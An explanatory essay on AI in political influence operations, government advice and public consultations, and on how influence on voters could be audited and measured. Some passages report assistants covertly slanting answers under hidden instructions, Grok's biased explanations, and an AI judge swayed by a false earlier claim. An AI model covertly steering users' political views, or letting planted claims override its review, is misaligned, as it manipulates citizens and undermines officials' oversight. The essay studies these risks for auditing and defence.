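Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later joined OpenAI, created the Breakout Scale in 2020 to measure whether anyone outside an influence operation picks up its message. In the hypothetical examples below, a foreign operation claims that the pension deficit is a hoax.

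| Category | How far the message has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Fake accounts on X repeat the claim to one another and a few followers |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several | Unrelated groups on X discuss it, or the fake accounts also post it on Facebook |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Gardening groups on Facebook and students on TikTok share it |
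| 4 | Mainstream media | A national newspaper reports it as fact |
| 5 | Celebrities or other very prominent people | A famous footballer repeats it to 20 million followers |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The government postpones the referendum |

OpenAI has used the scale in its reports on operations that misused ChatGPT. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report, from May 2024, scored above 2. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. In August 2024, OpenAI placed an Iranian operation that wrote about the American presidential election at the low end of category 2. Most of its social media posts had received few or no likes, shares or comments.

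Two campaigns that OpenAI disclosed on 8 October 2026 got further. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, October 2026) reports that both combined ChatGPT with older tactics. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of the resulting false claims spread so widely that officials publicly denied them.

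The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names. The operators' AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

The articles would put the Iranian campaign in category 4 on the scale if any of the outlets counts as mainstream, even if few people read the articles. The scale is limited because it measures exposure to a claim, not whether people believe it. Similarly, an official denial shows that a claim had become prominent enough to worry someone, but not that people believed it, and the denial may have introduced the claim to a new audience.

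Both campaigns seem to have spread through institutions that people might trust, such as a research centre and news outlets. AI made the documents and comments easier to produce, but the comments that relied on AI alone got little attention, which fits the argument that attention is scarcer than text.

Covert campaigns can also have commercial aims. Tadepalli cites an investigation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell its chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that an anonymous account ever changed anyone's mind on the subject. That is plausible, but such accounts could still mislead a legislator or journalist about how many people care.

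### Political AI that does not hide

Most worries about AI in elections concern deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings or images. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 72 people who worked on or against online propaganda in Taiwan and India, about what they had seen around the 2024 elections. The interviewees in Taiwan were fact-checkers, officials and others who defend against propaganda. Those in India also included people who make political content, such as influencers and consultants.

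The defenders in both places had expected AI mainly to deceive voters with hostile fakes. They saw relatively few of those among the many other uses. Daepp and colleagues sort AI portrayals of politicians by whether they flatter or attack, and by whether viewers can tell that they are artificial:

| | Obviously AI | AI use hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Flattering** | "Soft fakes": India's prime minister as a dancing rapper | "Auth fakes": a candidate's speech dubbed into other languages with permission |
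| **Hostile** | "Deep roasts": two opposition leaders in a Bollywood scene about failure | "Deepfakes": a speech altered to include statements the politician never made |

Indian creators often deliberately made their use of AI obvious. One consultant had a candidate drawn in a more cartoonish style so that nobody would mistake the picture for a photograph, and said the message still got through. The law was one reason for this caution. One influencer became more careful about facts after being arrested, and the founder of an AI company began adding visible watermarks after a scandal over a fake video of an actress. Reputation was another reason, because an influencer who deceives people can lose years of future work.

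These creators had an obvious reason to tell researchers that they avoid deception, and several spoke under their own names. The interviews also can't show what share of political AI content was honest. But the defenders, who had no such motive, reported fewer deepfakes than they had expected.

Content that discloses its use of AI can still manipulate people, just as the "Daisy" advertisement did without hiding its purpose. But viewers can at least recognise such content as propaganda.

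In Taiwan, defenders were more concerned about distortion, making some stories seem more common than they are and crowding out others. When a government alert about a satellite was mistranslated as a missile warning, operators used a burst of AI-varied posts to try to shape how people understood the event. Operators used to copy and paste the same message, which readers could recognise as spam. AI can word each copy differently, and Daepp and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more likely to take such posts as a sign of real consensus. Even if every post were accurate or a matter of opinion, readers would be misled about how many people wrote them.

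Law and reputation do little to restrain the people behind these posts. People who post anonymously don't put their careers at risk, and foreign operators may be beyond the reach of the courts. The restraint that Daepp and colleagues found among Indian influencers is therefore poor evidence of how a hostile state would behave.

### Coordinated AI accounts

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, warns that AI swarms could make this kind of distortion much more effective. Its 22 authors include Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time of the fieldwork. They define a swarm as a group of AI agents that keep consistent identities, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, work across platforms and need little human supervision.

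The article separates documented trends from projections, and the distinction is important because most of the harm it describes is in the second group.

| | Observed | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | People ran Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter | Thousands of AI personas run with little supervision and learn from each reaction |
| Public opinion | AI changed firmly held beliefs in the laboratory | Fake majorities change beliefs across a whole population |
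| AI training data | The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites | Future models absorb the claims and repeat them to users |
| Elections | Deepfakes appeared in four countries' campaigns in 2024 | Coordinated doubt makes people accept a postponed election or a rejected result |

Few people visit the Pravda network's websites, which are also awkward to use. It is reasonable to infer that the sites are meant for the programs that collect text for training AI, but this inference doesn't show how much any model has learned from them.

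The 2016 operation is the best-measured case. Researchers found that only 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and they detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The *Science* article argues that the operation may also have aimed to spread distrust, and that it was limited by the cost and speed of human labour. AI would remove those limits, but it wouldn't necessarily get the posts seen by more people. The forecast of wider reach depends on agents finding receptive communities and winning followers in them, and the article gives no example of a swarm that has done so with a measurable effect on opinion.

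The article describes the routes to harm as conditional and names several things that could weaken them, including public scepticism and a return to trusted news outlets. Platforms would also lose money if fake accounts drove real users away, so they have a reason to act, although the article predicts that they will limit the problem rather than end it. Among other measures, it proposes an international observatory to collect verified evidence.

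Fake accounts could do some harm even if nobody believed them. People who know that much of what they read online may come from AI may stop trusting real people too, and anyone can dismiss a genuine critic as a bot. Exposure could therefore help an operator who mainly wants to spread distrust, and the Breakout Scale would be a poor way to detect this harm.

### The operations nobody caught

Published cases include only operations that somebody noticed, so if clumsy operators are easier to catch, covert influence will look less competent than it is. Suppose there are 16 clumsy operations and 4 skilled ones, and investigators catch three-quarters of the clumsy operations but only a quarter of the skilled ones. They will publish 12 clumsy cases and 1 skilled case. Skilled operations will then make up 8% of published cases but 20% of all operations.

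OpenAI's reports cover even less, because the company can examine only the use of its own systems. An operator who runs an open model on private computers would never appear in them. Some operations may also score low because their accounts were banned early, leaving them little time to reach category 3.

The same difficulty affects legal campaigning. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* describes how Donald Trump's 2016 campaign seemed to neglect data and lag in advertising. It later emerged that the campaign had relied heavily on digital ads and on voters' social media data from the firm Cambridge Analytica. The most important uses of AI in the 2026 midterms may likewise remain unknown until 2027 or later.

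An operation that reaches millions of people gives them, and several rival campaigns, a chance to notice it. An undetected operation is therefore more likely to be small, slow or aimed at a few influential people than to be a mass campaign. A company that slants its own AI assistant is an exception, because it can reach millions of people without creating fake accounts, and each user sees only their own conversation.

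## AI advice inside government

An AI system can change a national decision without persuading the public if the people who make the decision rely on it. Suppose an assistant omits higher contributions from a list of pension reforms, and a legislator's researcher checks the list with a different product that runs on the same model and also omits them. Ten million voters would then choose between retiring at 65 and retiring at 68, without the option of paying higher contributions.

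Most countries can't train a leading model, so their officials are likely to use the same few. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare this dependence to reliance on SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment messages. A country cut off from SWIFT knows it is being pressured, but a ministry may not notice that its assistant treats some reforms as unreasonable. Governments can customise a model or run an open one on their own computers, but this takes skilled staff, and someone still has to decide which values to build in.

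### What leaders and their staff use AI for

In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he used AI "quite often", if only for a second opinion. For example, he asked it what others had done and whether "we should think the complete opposite" (Thanh Danh, *AI in government?*, 2025). He used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat, according to Slashdot's *Swedish PM Under Fire For Using AI In Role*, which draws on the Guardian. Kristersson's spokesman said that the prime minister gave them no sensitive information and used the answers only as a "ballpark".

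A leader who asks an AI model what other countries have done is using it much like a search engine, and asking for the opposite view could protect the leader from agreeable advisers. But the model determines which countries its answer mentions and how strong a case it makes. The public knows that Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson uses AI this way only because he mentioned it in an interview.

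In November 2026, a train passenger photographed an aide to British prime minister Andy Burnham apparently using ChatGPT. Downing Street said the aide had wanted comments on an already drafted speech and that the final speech used none of the suggestions, according to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026).

More consequential uses are harder to check. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) reports from interviews with British officials that text from a language model has gone into an act of parliament. The officials spoke anonymously and had decided not to publicise the model's use, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the wording affected what the law does. Dunn also reports that AI analysed departments' bids for money in the June 2025 Spending Review, and concludes that foreign-made software now helps decide what the government spends. That conclusion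 may be too strong, because "analysed" could mean anything from summarising the bids to ranking them.

Irish government departments let civil servants use certain AI tools but forbid them to use AI to generate answers to questions from members of parliament (TDs), according to *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026). The departments were describing their own conduct, and the ban doesn't necessarily stop an official from asking a chatbot what to think before writing an answer.

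None of these cases shows that AI advice led a government to a worse decision. They do show that people close to power use these tools, but private use leaves few records, so the lack of known harm is only mildly reassuring.

### Sorting what the public writes

The UK government has published much more about Consult, a tool it built to sort responses to public consultations. A language model reads the answers to each open question and proposes themes. Officials check and edit the themes, and the model then assigns the responses to them.

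Consult's first live use was on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, which drew just over 2,000 responses. Scottish officials also read every response. The UK government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* (May 2025) reports that differences between how the officials and the tool sorted responses into themes had a negligible effect on how the themes ranked.

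In a much larger job, Consult later sorted more than 50,000 responses to an independent commission's review of the water industry in England and Wales. This took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* credits the tool with speeding up the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. The Independent Commission's *interim summary of responses* describes a more modest role, in which the tool helped staff identify key themes. Staff also reviewed responses from stakeholders by hand.

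The government compared Consult with two groups of human experts. The tool agreed with at least one group almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison favours the tool, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching one in particular. On a yes-or-no question, for example, any answer the tool gave would match one of the groups whenever they disagreed.

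The notes to the same announcement give a fairer comparison using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls whenever one reviewer assigns a theme that the other does not.

| Comparison | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Consult and human reviewers, Scottish consultation | 0.76 |
| Consult and the first group of experts, water review | 0.79 |
| Consult and the second group of experts, water review | 0.82 |
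| The two groups of experts with each other, water review | 0.74 |

On this measure, Consult was about as consistent with the experts as they were with each other, or slightly more so. That is a good result for the main themes, but it doesn't show how well the tool handles an unusual argument. Suppose 50,000 people respond to a pension consultation, and 500 of them explain how decades of roofing damage a person's knees. If Consult filed all 500 under "general opposition", the other 99% of responses would be sorted as before and the ranking of themes would hardly change, but the minister might never hear the argument.

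A tired human team could make the same mistake, but one tool could repeat it in all of the roughly 500 consultations the UK government runs each year. A tool can be consistent and still be biased, although a Scottish official praised Consult because it "takes away the bias and makes it more consistent".

Officials will probably check less as they come to trust the tool. The government plans to use it on major consultations without anyone reading every response, though officials will still review the themes and the sorting on a dashboard. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* gives a median review time of 23 seconds per response in the Scottish trial. At that rate, the 22 hours of checking in the water review would have covered about 3,400 of the 50,000 responses.

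The Home Office may already be further along this path. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), an investigation by the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, reports that officials use two AI tools in every asylum decision, to summarise cases and search country information. It also reports that the department's experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. Spot checks found higher error rates than the pilot had. These decisions are about individuals rather than a whole country, but a ministry could just as easily stop checking summaries of policy evidence.

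A tool that sorts consultation responses accurately can still mislead officials if many of the responses are fake. The British health department judged that bots had generated 77% of almost 120,000 responses to a 2023 consultation on smoking and youth vaping, according to *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’* (Bowthorpe, 2026). Nearly all of the bot responses opposed restrictions on vapes, so an accurate summary of the full set would have reported overwhelming opposition. The department excluded the suspected fakes, leaving roughly 28,000 responses. This safeguard seems to have worked, provided it didn't exclude many real people who had copied a campaign's wording.

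Officials also have to decide how a model should analyse the evidence. Leam (2026) reports in *AI archetypes for policy analysis* that Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle analysed 63 United Nations documents using four approaches and found no technical criterion for choosing between them. Whoever sets up the tool is therefore making a judgement about what the government will see, even if the choice looks like an IT decision.

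### Looking for AI text in public documents

Outsiders can look for signs of AI writing in what governments publish. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) reports a July 2026 pilot of this approach with 3,068 documents from six Chinese and four American sources. The pilot compared documents from 2024 to April 2026 with a baseline from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Pangram, a commercial detector, divided each document into sections, classified each one, and estimated what fraction of the document AI had written.

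The table gives the average fraction for each source, with 95% confidence intervals for 2026.

| Source | 2021 | 2025 | 2026 | Documents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLA Daily, the Chinese army's newspaper (commentary) | 0% | 16% | 14% (9–21%) | 100 |
| China's internet regulator | 1% | 7% | 13% (7–19%) | 100 |
| China's science ministry | 0% | 4% | 11% (2–21%) | 42 |
| Official commentary on Chinese policies | 0% | 2% | 1% (0–2%) | 100 |
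| Chinese State Council policy documents | 0% | 1% | 1% (0–2%) | 19 |
| Other Chinese ministries' documents | 0% | 0% | 0% (0–1%) | 65 |
| Military Review, a US Army journal | 0% | 4% | 10% (4–17%) | 35 |
| News from DARPA, the US military research agency | 0% | 4% | 8% (0–20%) | 13 |
| Federal Register, the US government's official journal | 0% | 0% | 1% (0–3%) | 86 |
| White House science office | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5 |

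Four sources had a statistically significant signal of AI-written text in 2026: PLA Daily, the internet regulator, the science ministry and Military Review. An average of 13% could mean that AI wrote all of 13 documents in every 100, or about an eighth of every document.

Atkinson and O'Bryan did not measure the detector's error rates on these documents. The 2021 results are a partial check, because anything flagged in them is almost certainly a false alarm, and the averages were 1% or less. There is no similar check on how much AI text the detector missed. Paraphrasing can defeat detectors, and there is little independent evidence of Pangram's accuracy in Chinese. Pangram's maker also helped fund the study, though independent evaluations had already rated Pangram the best commercial detector.

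The pilot suggests, on thin evidence, that AI writing is closer to policymaking in China than in the United States. The detector found almost no sign of AI writing in the Chinese documents with the most legal force, those from the State Council and the ministries. The Chinese internet regulator's score combines eleven parts of its website, including news and commentary, and one text scored as entirely AI-written is an essay praising a new policy. The White House science office contributed only five documents in 2026. If AI had written a fifth of the office's output, a sample of five would still contain no AI-written document about a third of the time.

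Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would reveal little about who made a decision. It would miss the case that matters for manipulation, in which a minister adopts a chatbot's recommendation and explains it in her own words. It would also flag an announcement that a press officer had AI write, even if the minister had settled the policy after months of argument.

The method is more useful for deciding where to investigate. Anyone can repeat it every month without a government's cooperation, and it can cover the American defence department, which doesn't have to list its uses of AI in the inventories that other agencies publish. A sudden rise in one ministry's score would be a good reason to ask which AI systems its staff had started using.

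### Whether officials defer to AI

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system and discount evidence that contradicts it. Bengio and colleagues describe two forms, in which people either overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it or act on the system's wrong advice. Research in aviation, medicine and other fields has documented both, but the strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

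*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research which found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot on their minds. Ministers with full diaries are often in this position. The paper adds that language models, unlike older automated systems, can make their advice seem more credible by explaining it fluently.

Experiments on public decisions have had more mixed results. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested for automation bias and for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice mainly when it fits a stereotype one already holds.

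| Participants | More deference to an algorithm than to a human expert? | Selective adherence? |
|---|---|---|
| 605 | No | Not tested |
| 904 | No | Yes, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person |
| 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

The civil servants took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made them more alert to bias. If so, their caution may fade, and civil servants in a country without such a scandal may be less careful.

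These results show only that officials were no more inclined to accept bad advice from an algorithm than from an expert, not that they resist bad advice. The algorithms also supplied simple predictions, whereas a chatbot can keep answering an official's objections.

Selective adherence would make ministers more confident in their existing opinions rather than move them all towards one model's slant. A minister who already favoured retirement at 68 might treat a supportive briefing as independent confirmation. The Dutch experiments were about stereotypes of groups of people, though, so extending their results to policy opinions is a guess.

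### Advice on foreign policy

Foreign policy gives officials more room to act on private advice, because much of the evidence is secret and decisions may be urgent. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios about military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen2 72B and the smaller of two Llama models recommended significantly more escalation than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. The models often recommended milder action for China and Russia than for the United States and the United Kingdom.

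All seven models date from 2024, and developers have since replaced them several times, so the results are a poor guide to which way any current model leans. They are still good evidence that a foreign ministry's choice of model can affect the advice it gets. The results cover only what models recommend in invented crises, not whether any official would follow the recommendation.

A model can mislead a diplomat through the information it provides as well as its recommendations. Dunn cites an October 2025 test in which ISD asked four chatbots hundreds of questions about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, in five languages. Nearly a fifth of the answers cited Russian state media or sources linked to Russian intelligence. Citing a source doesn't mean endorsing it, and an analyst may want to know what Moscow is claiming, but an analyst who asks for a quick summary may not check where each statement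 came from.

Out-of-date information can be just as dangerous. In January 2026, after American forces had entered Venezuela, ChatGPT told a Wired reporter that no invasion had happened and attributed the reports to misinformation. It was most likely relying on old training data. An official who trusted such an answer in the first hours of a crisis would be badly misinformed, even though no bias or hostile intent was involved.

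### Why a few advisers matter, and what catches their mistakes

Based on the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, an assistant would need about 95,000 persuasive conversations to gain 20,000 votes in the pension referendum. But an omission in a single briefing can change the choice all 10 million voters face. Mistakes by a small group are also less likely to cancel out, particularly if its members consult the same model.

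A ministry's advice usually passes through several people before it becomes a decision, and each can catch an error. Suppose an AI assistant omits a serious option from one briefing in ten. The official who asked for the briefing, an outside adviser and a parliamentary researcher each have an even chance of noticing. If they check independently, in 1.25% of cases the option is still missing when the decision is made. If the adviser and the researcher instead ask the same model whether anything is missing, and its answers never reveal the omission, the figure is 5%.

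Rival advice works best when it comes from people with different information and different interests. A roofers' union is more likely than a second chatbot to notice that a briefing ignores manual work. AI can sometimes provide useful rival advice too. A former British civil servant told Dunn that officials in the 1990s had a "monopoly on advice" to ministers. Downing Street later hired its own data scientists, whose analysis could contradict a department's claims. A minister who uses a chatbot to question a department's briefing gains a similar check, unless the department used the same chatbot to write it.

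A different AI is not automatically an independent check. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening step could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence itself. A ministry may therefore weaken a second model's review by telling it that the first model has already approved a briefing. Telling the judge to ignore earlier claims also has a drawback, because some of those claims are helpful corrections.

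Written reasons make errors easier to trace. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend decision records, and argue that a reviewer needs to know what information officials relied on, what rule or objective they applied and why it fitted the facts. For AI advice, the record should also include the model, the question and the full answer. Officials should write the reasons themselves, because a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. They may also check the advice more carefully if they have to defend their reasons later, since accountability appears to affect automation bias.

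Reviewers outside the ministry need the evidence as well as the reasons. If the ministry published the consultation responses with its AI summary, the union could find the 500 letters about roofing that the summary left out and point out the omission before the ballot papers went to the printer.

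## How influence on a population could be detected

A shift in the opinions of 10 million voters is harder to trace than an omission from a ministry's summary. Suppose support for the later pension age rises from 48% to 51% over a year in which the main assistants also become slightly more favourable to it. The assistants may have caused the rise, or voters may have responded to bad accounts published by the pension fund. Those accounts may also have caused the change in the assistants.

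### Bias, effect and intent

Evidence that an assistant is biased is easy to mistake for evidence that it changed a vote, or that someone meant it to. Each claim needs its own support:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant has a directional bias | Its answers to matched questions repeatedly lean one way | Whether anyone read or believed them |
| The bias changed opinions | People who received it moved further than similar people who did not | Whether anyone wanted this |
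| Someone intended it | Instructions, training records, internal messages or a witness | How many people it affected |

In the eight-week experiment, the researchers wrote the hidden instruction themselves, so intent was certain, but the effect was barely detectable. Auditors who examined Grok's explanations of abortion posts found a clear bias and the instruction behind it, but no evidence of intent or of an effect.

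Even bias can be hard to establish. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had five versions of commercial chatbots score 40 actions by recent American presidents from −5 (very harmful to the country) to +5 (very beneficial). Barack Obama's actions averaged +2.65, Joe Biden's averaged +2.04, and Donald Trump's two terms averaged −0.67 and −2.95. All five chatbots ranked the administrations in the same order. Republicans and Democrats could disagree about whether these scores show bias or good judgement, and there is no agreed set of correct scores to settle the matter. A change in an assistant is easier to establish, because its answers can be compared with its earlier ones.

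### Asking the same questions every day

A repeated audit needs a fixed list of questions and access to the assistants, but no data about citizens. The largest example is *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025), which put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. This cost about $33,500, plus $11,300 in free credits from two of the developers.

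The news also changes during a campaign, so Cen and colleagues included questions whose answers shouldn't depend on it, such as how important an issue was before 2024. Eight of the models had no internet access, so any lasting change in their answers probably came from the developer. The researchers found both gradual drift and sudden shifts. Some shifts coincided with announced updates, while others had no known explanation.

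Chatbots' answers also vary at random, and an auditor could mistake this variation for a real change. To measure it, Vasilyev asked each chatbot the same questions twice in a row, every day for 30 days before the 2026 midterms. The two sets of scores differed by 0.27–0.39 points on average for the Claude and Gemini chatbots, and by 0.55 for Mistral's. Scores from consecutive days differed by another 0.08–0.20 points, probably because the order of the questions changed each day. Waiting another 24 days added only 0.06–0.14 points to the difference for all the chatbots except Mistral's. An auditor who compared one set of answers from September with one from October would have seen mostly noise.

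Three real changes stood out against that background, and users would have seen little or no sign of them. Claude Sonnet 5's scores were different on six days when its stated training data was also more recent than usual. Claude Opus 5 became much more neutral on five days in the week before its successor's release. Mistral's answers changed mid-month, when the company altered the system behind its chat product, and stayed different.

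Audits can still miss a bias. Cen and colleagues reached the models through developer interfaces because chat products limited the number of questions and personalised their answers. Ordinary users may therefore have received different answers. Vasilyev used the chat products themselves, but could cover only 55 items. Both audits were about American politics, and Cen and colleagues' software for comparing answers handles only English. A country auditing assistants in its own languages would also need a way to compare answers in each of them.

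An assistant could also slant its answers only for certain people. Cen and colleagues tested a simple version of this by adding lines such as "I am a Democrat" to their questions, and every model they analysed changed its answers to some extent. An auditor with a new account would miss any slant that depends on months of remembered conversations. A country could ask volunteers to submit the answers they get on their own accounts, and keep some of its questions secret so that a company couldn't prepare for them.

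Velez and colleagues argue that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so audits should be able to expose it. This argument is strong when a company slants its answers for everyone, but weaker when it targets a few thousand voters or officials.

### A panel of citizens

To find out whether a slant changes opinions, researchers have to compare people who received it with people who didn't. A country could recruit several thousand citizens, randomly assign each one an assistant, and survey them every few months for years. News would affect all the groups alike, so a lasting difference would probably come from the assistants. Such a national panel is still a proposal. The eight-week experiment comes closest, although it varied a hidden instruction within one assistant rather than comparing commercial products.

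The main difficulty is size. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call the study's power, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. For two groups of equal size, each group then needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − r²) / d²

people. Here d is the effect in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between people's answers in a baseline survey and their later answers. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A baseline survey helps because most differences between people existed before the experiment, and researchers can adjust for them.

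| True effect (SD) | People per group, no baseline survey | People per group, baseline correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 (one overt conversation) | 120 | 44 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 570 |
| 0.034 (eight weeks of covert persuasion) | 13,600 | 4,900 |
| 0.017 | 54,300 | 19,600 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. If only half of the panel used their assigned assistant, an average effect of 0.034 SD would shrink to 0.017 SD, and each group would need 19,600 people instead of 4,900.

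Velez and colleagues had only 2,566 people in their main comparison, but they had measured each person's opinion up to six times beforehand. This helped reduce the standard error, a measure of the estimate's random variation, to 0.018 SD, roughly half what it would otherwise have been. Even a study that precise has only about a 47% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.034 SD with the usual two-sided test.

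Recruitment would be difficult too. About one in 1,600 of the voters whom Velez and colleagues emailed joined the experiment, and 81% of those completed the final survey. At those rates, two groups of 4,900 would require about 19 million invitations, nearly twice the number of voters in the pension referendum. A government could offer more money, but volunteers would still differ from the public. In the experiment, 52% of participants were registered Democrats, compared with 39% of registered voters in the same states.

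A panel that follows many policies will also produce false alarms. With 20 policies and no real effects, one result on average would be significant at the 5% level by chance. A stricter test that corrects for this would raise the required group size from 4,900 to about 9,300 people.

Another proposal is for a ministry to study its own decisions by randomly choosing which briefings staff draft with an AI assistant and which they draft without one. Independent reviewers would then count the serious options each briefing leaves out. If the assistant raised the share of briefings with an omission from 5% to 10%, the ministry would need about 430 briefings of each type to detect the difference. For outsiders, Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest checking a fixed set of public documents for AI text every month, with the selection rules registered in advance.

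### When an influence reaches everyone

A panel that assigns people to different assistants measures only the difference between those assistants' effects. If one assistant moves its users 0.10 SD towards "yes" and another moves its users 0.08 SD, the panel will show a difference of 0.02 SD and miss most of the influence. If both have the same effect, it will show no difference.

Adding a group without AI would help only partly. Few people would give up assistants for a year, and those who did would still read articles and posts that others wrote with AI, as in the network model.

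Suppose 40% of the country uses AI assistants, which move their users 3 points towards "yes". The other 60% hear the same arguments from friends and newspapers and move 2 points. Average opinion has moved 2.4 points, but a comparison of users with non-users will show only a 1-point effect. If the influence reaches everyone equally, the comparison will show no effect, however large the shift, because there is no unaffected control group.

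Measuring the whole country before and after avoids that problem, but the measured change then includes the effects of everything else that happened. Researchers could instead audit the assistants on 50 policies, survey the public on the same 50 before and after, and check whether opinion moved furthest where the assistants leaned most. Such a pattern would suggest influence, but it could also arise if the same news had shifted both the assistants' answers and public opinion.

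### Before and after an update

When a company updates its assistant, users of rival assistants can serve as a comparison group. To use them, researchers need the date of the update and frequent opinion surveys that ask people which assistant they use. The figures below are invented:

| Support for the later pension age | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of the updated assistant | 48% | 52% | +4 points |
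| Users of other assistants | 50% | 52% | +2 points |

The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the second change from the first. The remaining 2 points are the estimated effect of the update, and the other 2 are attributed to whatever affected everyone. This is correct only if both groups would have moved by the same amount without the update, and if the update didn't affect the rivals' users. The method therefore can't measure an influence that had already reached everyone.

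*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026) applied the same method to elections. It compared eight American states that held primaries in May 2026 with 22 that held them later. Politics rose from about 0.4% to 0.5% of Claude conversations in the May states and barely changed in the others. The paper estimated that a primary increased politics' share of conversations by about 20%. It also repeated the comparison for other topics, most of which a primary shouldn't affect. Of 210 topics in all, only two increased more than politics did, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

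The primaries changed how often people used Claude for politics, but the study didn't measure whether Claude changed their opinions. The same is true of Zu's comparison of conversations before and after the 2024 election result. For a study of programming, Anthropic selected conversations from before and after a model release so that researchers could compare use. Using a model release to measure a shift in political opinion remains a proposal.

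Comparing opinion changes among users of an updated assistant with those among users of other assistants would often fail to isolate the update's influence. Companies may not announce an update, although a daily audit could reveal its date. Rivals may release their own updates in the same week. People may also choose assistants partly for political reasons, in which case a big news story could affect the two groups' opinions differently. The surveys would also have to be large. If researchers interviewed new people each time, detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations would require about 3,100 users of the updated assistant and 3,100 users of other assistants before the update, and the same numbers again after it.

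An outage of an AI assistant could reveal how much public writing depends on AI, though a few hours without the assistant probably wouldn't change many opinions on issues such as pensions. If a phrase that one assistant uses often almost disappeared from political posts while the service was down, researchers would have good evidence that it came from the assistant. Some users would switch to a rival during the outage, so the test would underestimate how much they rely on AI in general.

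### Analysing conversations without reading them

Only an AI company can see what its assistant told all its users. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot that let outside researchers study Claude's conversations indirectly in spring 2026. The teams came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Each team wrote questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations. The teams received only totals and descriptions of groups of similar conversations. None of the three projects was about political influence.

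Anthropic has used the same tool to study political conversations. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 0.51% of American conversations in one week of September were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share about elections or voting rose to more than 5% on Election Day. People were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races, ballot measures and other low-profile contests. These figures could help auditors decide what to ask and when, because an audit in September about the best-known candidates would miss the questions where voters rely on Claude most.

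The share of conversations counted as political depends heavily on the definition. About 5.75% of the September conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* put politics at about half a percent of conversations, because it counted only those whose main topic was politics or public records. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) put election-related activity at just over 1% in the weeks before that year's vote, but that figure covered all of the company's products, including those for businesses.

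To detect influence, a company would have to analyse the assistant's answers as well as users' questions, and separate changes in the assistant from changes in what people ask. Suppose 5% of answers to neutral questions and 30% of answers to argumentative ones are slanted. If argumentative questions rise from 20% to 36% of the total as a referendum approaches, the overall share of slanted answers rises from 10% to 14%, although the assistant hasn't changed. The company can correct for this by recalculating the later figure with the original mix of questions, which brings it back to 10%.

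*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) used this method on four weeks of conversations with GPT-4.1. The model gradually asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions. The decline remained after the researchers held the mix of users' emotional states at its first-week level, so a change in that mix could not explain it.

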